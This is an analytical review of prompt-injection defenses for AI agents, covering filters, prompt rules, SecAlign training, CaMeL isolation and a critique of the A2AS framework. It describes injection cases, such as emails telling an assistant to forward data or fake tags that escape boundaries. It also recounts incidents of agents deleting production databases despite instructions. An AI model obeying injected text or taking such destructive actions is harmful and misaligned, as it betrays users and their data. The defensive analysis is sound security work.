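Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 prompts include 100 attacks, and that a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of safe prompts. It blocks 95 attacks and 9,999 safe prompts, so only about 0.9% of the blocked prompts are attacks. For half of the blocked prompts to be attacks, the filter could wrongly block only about one in 10,500 safe prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that "even modest false-positive rates" can make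 a safeguard unusable, because safe prompts often make up most of real traffic.

Tests are often too small to show whether a filter is that accurate. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 safe tool results in Liu's two agent benchmarks. Even if those results were a random sample of real traffic, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.16%, or about 1,600 per million safe results.

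Like a robust model, the filter is worth having if attacks do enough harm. In the example, it blocks about 105 safe prompts for each attack it stops, which a company would probably accept to prevent a diverted bank transfer. Leaving an agent that handles payments unprotected is therefore hard to justify, even if every available filter is imperfect.

An imperfect filter also makes attacks harder. If it catches 95% of independent attempts, an attacker will fail 19 times on average before succeeding, and each failure gives the company a chance to notice the attack. But that chance only helps if somebody reads the alerts, which is difficult when more than 99% of them are false.

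The filter can also be one layer among several. If a second defense stops 80% of the attacks that get past the filter, only 1% of all attacks get through both. Two detectors may let through much more than 1%, because the same wording can fool both. A rule in program code that forbids payments to new accounts is a better second layer, since it works even when nobody has recognized the attack.

### Security instructions in the prompt

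An operator can also tell the model to distrust outside content. Neelou and colleagues grant that this can work, but say it is hard to make consistent across models. They cite *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models obey the operator when the user's instructions conflict with the operator's. For example, the operator's message asked for at least ten sentences and the user's for fewer than five. A program checked which demand each answer met across 1,200 combinations of tasks and conflicting demands.

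The six models, all from 2024, followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time. When two instructions conflicted, they followed only the operator's instruction 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model, and rarely mentioned the conflict. All six were also biased toward certain outputs, such as lowercase text, regardless of which instruction had priority.

The study tested conflicting demands about format rather than attacks, and a model might treat a demand for short answers differently from a demand to send money to a stranger. Wording also made a large difference. When Geng and colleagues labeled the two demands and stated which one had priority, the four stronger models obeyed that priority 70% to 81% of the time. The study supports the criticism that protection varies between models, though its figures are too old to describe current models. The same criticism applies to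 A2AS, which puts its own security instructions in the context window.

### Security training

SecAlign, which Neelou and colleagues use as their example of security training, changes the model itself. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) started with a public collection of instructions, data and correct answers. They created each training example by adding an instruction from one item to the data of another. They paired it with a good answer, which follows the original instruction, and a bad answer, which follows the injected one. Both answers were already in the collection, so nobody had to write or grade them.

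Training minimizes

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(g)/π₀(g)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]).

π(g) and π(b) are the probabilities the model gives to the good and bad answers, and π₀ marks the same probabilities before this training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. L falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. Earlier methods only rewarded the good answer, which does little to make one particular bad answer less likely because a language model has so many possible answers.

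Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on 208 tasks, including attacks that a computer had optimized against each model. SecAlign cut the strongest attack's success rate from 89% to 1% on Mistral 7B and from 97% to 8% on Llama 3 8B, with no loss of general usefulness. StruQ, an earlier training method, had cut the rates only to 27% and 45%.

These results weaken two of the three objections to security training. The training took modest computing resources, since it needed four graphics processors and adjusted less than 0.5% of the model's weights. Constant retraining may also be less necessary than Neelou and colleagues suggest, because the model resisted kinds of attack absent from its training data. But *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later reported attacks that break defenses of this type, so a company would still need to train its model more than once.

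The third objection, that companies using someone else's model cannot benefit, is only partly right. The provider of a closed model can retrain it, even though those companies cannot. Chen and colleagues also used an improved version of SecAlign to build an open model with 70 billion parameters, which other companies can use without doing the training themselves.

### Isolation by design

Isolation does not depend on a model recognizing an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues published the leading example, CaMeL, in 2025, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it in detail. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and schedules the payment. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the invoice and extracts the two values. The software that runs the program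 tags each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those tags against a policy before every tool call.

An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never receives the invoice. But it can still make the second model return the attacker's account number. The policy has to block the resulting payment, for example by prohibiting payments to any account whose number comes only from an invoice.

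CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure than several simpler defenses, at a "comparatively modest utility cost".

Isolation can also provide a guarantee, contrary to Section 2.2's claim about the four methods together. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of an email tool whose policy requires a trusted subject and body. If the system tracks the tags correctly, no change to untrusted data can affect the subject or body of a message the tool sends. The guarantee covers only what the policy mentions, so if the policy omits the recipient, the agent could still send a safe message to the wrong person.

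The complaint about complexity has some support. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) calls CaMeL an "academic prototype" and identifies three gaps: it trusts the user's first request, an attacker may manipulate its output, and information can leak through side channels such as timing. A company with an existing agent would have to restructure it and write policies for its tools. Isolation also works poorly for some tasks. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever an email requests, the first model cannot plan the steps without reading the email.

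But Neelou and colleagues do not measure this complexity or compare it with the losses that isolation could prevent. They say only that isolation may be impractical in many deployments, which is a reason not to use it everywhere. An assistant that pays invoices follows much the same steps each time, and one mistake can be expensive, so the extra engineering is easier to justify there. A company could isolate that assistant and use a cheaper filter for one that only summarizes news. Where the stakes are high, it could use both, as Liu recommends, since even the best detectors missed most injections that asked for a harmless but unrelated task.

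## A2AS, the proposed security layer for AI agents

In a September 2025 paper, Neelou and their co-authors propose A2AS as an alternative to these defenses. It is a security layer that needs no separate guard model, application restructuring or retraining. In their design, program code limits what an agent can do, and security rules in the model's context window help it defend itself. They say A2AS secures agents much as HTTPS secures web traffic.

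### The five controls

| Control | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior certificate | Lists the tools, files and other resources an agent may use | Program code that checks each action |
| Authenticated prompt | Gives each input a hash, a short string calculated from details such as its content and origin | Program code that checks the hash |
| Security boundary | Puts labeled tags around user requests and tool results | Program code to add the tags, and the model to respect them |
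| In-context defense | Tells the model to distrust outside content | The model's obedience |
| Codified policy | Sets rules for one application, such as never sending email | The model's obedience |

The name "codified policy" can mislead, because developers store and update these policies like program code but A2AS gives them to the model as text. A policy against sending email is therefore only an instruction, unless the certificate also withholds the tool that sends it.

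### How A2AS would protect an email assistant

Neelou and colleagues illustrate the controls with an assistant that summarizes email. Put together, their examples work like this:

1. The user asks for a review of all their emails for a weekly report. A2AS puts the request inside a "user" tag that contains an eight-character hash.
2. A2AS adds the in-context defense, four sentences that tell the model to treat tagged content as untrusted, not to follow instructions from tools by default, and to prevent unsafe requests. It also adds a policy that the application must not change or send emails.
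3. The email tool returns 1,337 messages, which A2AS puts inside a "tool" tag with its own hash. One message tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward something to the attacker.
4. The model should see that this instruction came from a tool and refuse it. In the paper's illustration, it reports the injection and leaves the message out of the summary.
5. If the model obeys the attacker, it will try to send an email. The sample certificate lists only two email functions, for listing and reading messages, so program code should block the attempt.

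The hash does not stop this attack. A2AS calculates it when messages arrive, after the attacker has written theirs, so the malicious text has a valid hash. A hash can reveal later changes to a text, but only if an attacker cannot also replace the hash. Neelou and colleagues compare the control to HMAC, a method that prevents such replacement by including a secret key in the calculation, but they do not specify a key or an algorithm.

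An attacker could try to escape the tags by writing a fake closing tag in an email, followed by a fake user request. The attacker would have to guess the hash to copy the tag exactly, but a language model reads tags as text and might accept an inexact copy. A program could remove such tags from incoming messages, but the paper does not describe this step. The defense text is also ambiguous, because it labels everything inside user tags as untrusted, including the request the model is supposed to carry out.

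The certificate is the strongest protection in the example, but it lets the assistant write its report to a file, so an injected instruction could still make the report false. In the policy example, the assistant must not process emails labeled "Confidential", but the model finds ten of them in the tool's output, so it has already received them. A program that removed labeled emails before they reached the model would be safer.

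A certificate might not stop the invoice attack. Neelou and colleagues would use one to make the assistant read-only so that it cannot schedule payments. But its output feeds the payment process, so the assistant could still pass on the attacker's account number. Their policy for this case is to have a person confirm bank details, although they say employees cannot reliably check invoices at scale.

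### The limitations that Neelou and colleagues admit

Neelou and colleagues list five limitations, which they call "operational factors" rather than flaws:

- The tags and instructions use extra tokens, the units of text that a model processes.
- Models differ in how they interpret the instructions, and some may only partly comply.
- Small models may not reason well enough to follow the instructions reliably.
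- A badly written certificate or policy can create a false sense of security.
- The rules are designed for text, so attacks through images or other media could get past them.

The A2AS paper's answer to partial compliance is that the controls back each other up. The certificate does provide backup, because it works whatever the model has read. The boundaries, defenses and policies provide much less backup for one another, because an injected instruction that gets the model to ignore one may get it to ignore all three. They depend on the model's reasoning, which is what the paper criticizes in other security prompts.

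### Evidence from similar defenses

Neelou and colleagues write that in-context defenses significantly reduce the success rate of attacks, but they report no experiment, and their roadmap lists benchmarking as future work. They described the paper as the first in a series, but more than a year later there seems to be no second paper and no published benchmark of A2AS. The best available evidence comes from tests of similar defenses.

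In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared a policy enforced by a program with the same policy written in the prompt. Their program sits between an agent and its tools and checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorizes each action. They tested both versions on 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
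|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
| Policy enforced by the program | 4% | 75% |

The prompt stopped so few attacks that its effect could be due to chance. The program stopped most attacks but made the agent less useful.

A stricter prompt produced a very different result in Yin's *The Same Zero* (2026). Yin told the model to ignore instructions in outside content and to take no high-risk action unless the user explicitly requested it. None of 360 attacks succeeded, compared with a third with no defense, but the agent also failed all 20 harmless tasks. Yin then tried a gate in program code, which allowed a high-risk action only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation. The gate stopped every attack and allowed all 20 harmless tasks.

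Both defenses also held when an attacker rewrote the attacks over seven rounds. With the gate, the model tried to take the malicious action in 83% of those cases, and the gate blocked it every time. With the prompt, the defense depended on the model continuing to refuse or failing to produce a complete command. Yin's test was small and used a simple agent built for it, so the exact rates may differ in real products.

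One security prompt did almost nothing, while another blocked both attacks and useful work. A company can't tell from either result how the four sentences in A2AS would perform with its own model. Attackers can also adapt to a defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attackers who did so succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defenses that mark or repeat trusted text.

Yin's results also suggest that a certificate alone is not enough. A check on what each tool could be told to do, such as which recipients it could write to, let through 6.7% of attacks. This rose to 30% once the attacker adapted, because some attacks use only permitted actions. The confirmation gate did better. A2AS also recommends human confirmation, but as a codified policy, which the model can ignore. Moving confirmation into program code would probably be the most useful change to the design.

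### The comparison with HTTPS

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, and uses digital signatures to check that the browser has reached the right site. These protections rest on cryptography, so a persuasive web page cannot make a forged signature valid. A2AS tags do not offer the same protection, because a persuasive email may lead a model to ignore them.

Authenticated prompts are the part of A2AS most like HTTPS, and they have a similar limit, since a malicious email can have a valid hash just as a phishing site can have a valid HTTPS certificate. Neelou and colleagues also compare security boundaries to sandboxed frames, which isolate one part of a web page from the rest. Browser code enforces that isolation whatever the frame contains, but an A2AS boundary depends entirely on the model following it. Their comparison of behavior certificates to Amazon's access policies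 is more accurate, because program code enforces both.

The analogy encourages people to rely on A2AS alone. Neelou told Help Net Security that A2AS was designed to be "the first and often the only AI security layer" that developers need. But the paper describes a strategy of several layers and contains no evidence that A2AS would be enough on its own.

### Permissions that depend on the task

A behavior certificate is a fixed list, which suits an agent that always does the same job but works less well for a general-purpose assistant. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money. A fixed policy either permits the tool, which allows theft while the agent is summarizing an inbox, or forbids it, which prevents legitimate refunds.

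In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose writing a new policy for each task. A language model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and information the developer trusts, such as the user's email addresses and file names. It does not see the contents of emails, so an attacker cannot use them to influence the policy. The model writes rules for that task, and ordinary program code checks every proposed action against them.

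For example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets it send messages only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject. The policy also forbids deleting anything. If the agent tries something else, the program blocks the action and returns the reason, so the agent can try another approach.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 office tasks, and averaged the results over five runs.

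| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

To test security, Tsai and Bagdasarian added an email with a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize email. With task-specific policies, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This result is promising, but it comes from one injected message in a test that they call preliminary.

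They also admit two basic limitations. The policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires. The model also cannot read untrusted content, so it cannot predict which actions to allow when the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". CaMeL, the isolation method, has trouble with the same kind of request.

Harm can also come from a series of individually acceptable actions. Neelou and colleagues describe an attack in which an assistant copies a customer list from a company database and emails it to a stranger. A certificate might permit both the database query and the email. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that security therefore depends on an agent's behavior over time rather than on individual actions. AIRGuard tries to address this by recording past actions and looking for risky sequences, such as reading a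 secret and then contacting an outside server.

Neelou and colleagues grouped Contextual Agent Security with three other methods that they said "lack practicality and universality". The complaint about practicality now looks weaker, because Google Cloud uses the design in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. UMass, which employs Bagdasarian, gives no figures on how well the product works, so this is evidence only that the design has been adopted.

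### The incidents Neelou cites

Neelou told Help Net Security that recent incidents showed the need for A2AS. The descriptions below follow that article, and the last column is an assessment of which control would have been most useful.

| System | What happened | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, a coding service | An agent deleted another company's production database | Certificate that excludes production systems |
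| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant | After a failed command, it imagined file operations and deleted nearly all files in a project | Confirmation before deletion, enforced in code |
| Gemini CLI | Attackers used weaknesses in it to run their own code | Certificate that lists approved commands |
| Microsoft Copilot | Malicious emails let attackers extract customer databases | Certificate that limits queries and recipients |
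| Gemini in Google Workspace | Hidden prompts in calendar invites and emails made it delete events and expose messages | Certificate without deletion, plus limits on sharing |
| ChatGPT with Gmail ("ShadowLeak") | Invisible HTML made an agent send inbox data to attackers | Certificate that limits where data can go |

The Replit incident is the clearest argument for enforcement in code. By Neelou's account, the agent acted "despite explicit instructions not to touch production systems". An in-context defense or a codified policy would have added more instructions like those that had just failed. A certificate could have worked, but only if it distinguished the production database from the test one. Replit could have achieved much the same protection by never giving the agent the production password.

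Help Net Security reports Neelou's view that A2AS could have helped by requiring approval for critical actions through "code-driven policies". In the paper, however, the policies are text for the model to read. Security boundaries would not have helped in the Replit incident or the Gemini CLI file deletion, since no outsider had inserted any text.

These incidents are also relevant to Neelou's prediction, still displayed on Adversa AI's website, that attacks on AI systems would become more frequent. The Replit deletion and the lost Gemini CLI files were accidents, so they are not evidence for it. The other four incidents involved attacks, but Help Net Security names no victims and does not distinguish criminal attacks from researchers' demonstrations.

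O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* gives the prediction some support. It reports that attackers began to hit production systems in late 2025, after two years in which prompt injection through outside content was mainly demonstrated in laboratories. Neelou seems to have been right about the direction, but the prediction had no number or deadline. Companies also run far more AI systems now, so a rise in attacks does not show that each system is at greater risk. The attacks also differ from the altered images that dominated the 2021 survey.

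### Who uses A2AS

A2AS has attracted interest from other vendors. IBM's *Establishing runtime security for agentic AI* repeats the comparison with HTTPS, and AccuKnox's *Zero Trust Agentic AI Security eBook* has a chapter on the framework. Both companies sell related products, and neither publication shows that anyone has used A2AS to stop an attack.

The A2AS project has also been offering certificates to open-source developers. In January 2026, *Add A2AS Certificate* (a2as-team, 2026) proposed one for DiffGraph-CLI, a tool that analyzes code changes. The proposal added a 273-line description of the agent and changed none of its code. The team wrote that A2AS had already certified the project, but the maintainers still had not accepted the file by June. An automated reviewer found that the certificate gave the wrong location for four of the program's components.

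a2as-team's *Add A2AS Certificate* for another project, llms-generator, shows more clearly what certification leaves out. An automated reviewer warned that the certified agent was open to prompt injection because it copies the contents of files straight into its prompt. The reviewer was not fully reliable, since it also mistook the certificate's correct date for an error. But the certificate reproduces the prompt, and the weakness is visible there. A certificate of this kind describes what an agent does and does not establish that the agent is secure.

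Some developers welcome that description. Lin (2026), in *Security Declaration for AI Agents*, accepted a certificate for a small chatbot with a weather tool and a time tool. Lin valued having a list of the agent's abilities that software could check. Each certificate applies to one version of the code, so a developer has to issue a new one whenever the agent's functions change.

Enforcement requires separate software, which Wallarm, where Neelou works, sells. In a blog post, Wallarm says of actions outside a certificate, "If it's not certified, it doesn't happen." But its product documentation, *Behavior Cert*, describes a weaker control that compares an agent's behavior with its certificate and reports any difference. If the customer has turned on a policy feature, the software also proposes a rule for blocking uncertified actions. Even if a report arrives within seconds, the agent could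 already have deleted a database.

Wallarm's software can also draft a certificate from an agent's past behavior for a person to review and sign. This saves work, but if the agent already has more access than it needs, the draft may make that access official. The reviewer has to decide what the agent should be able to do, which can't be determined from its past behavior alone.
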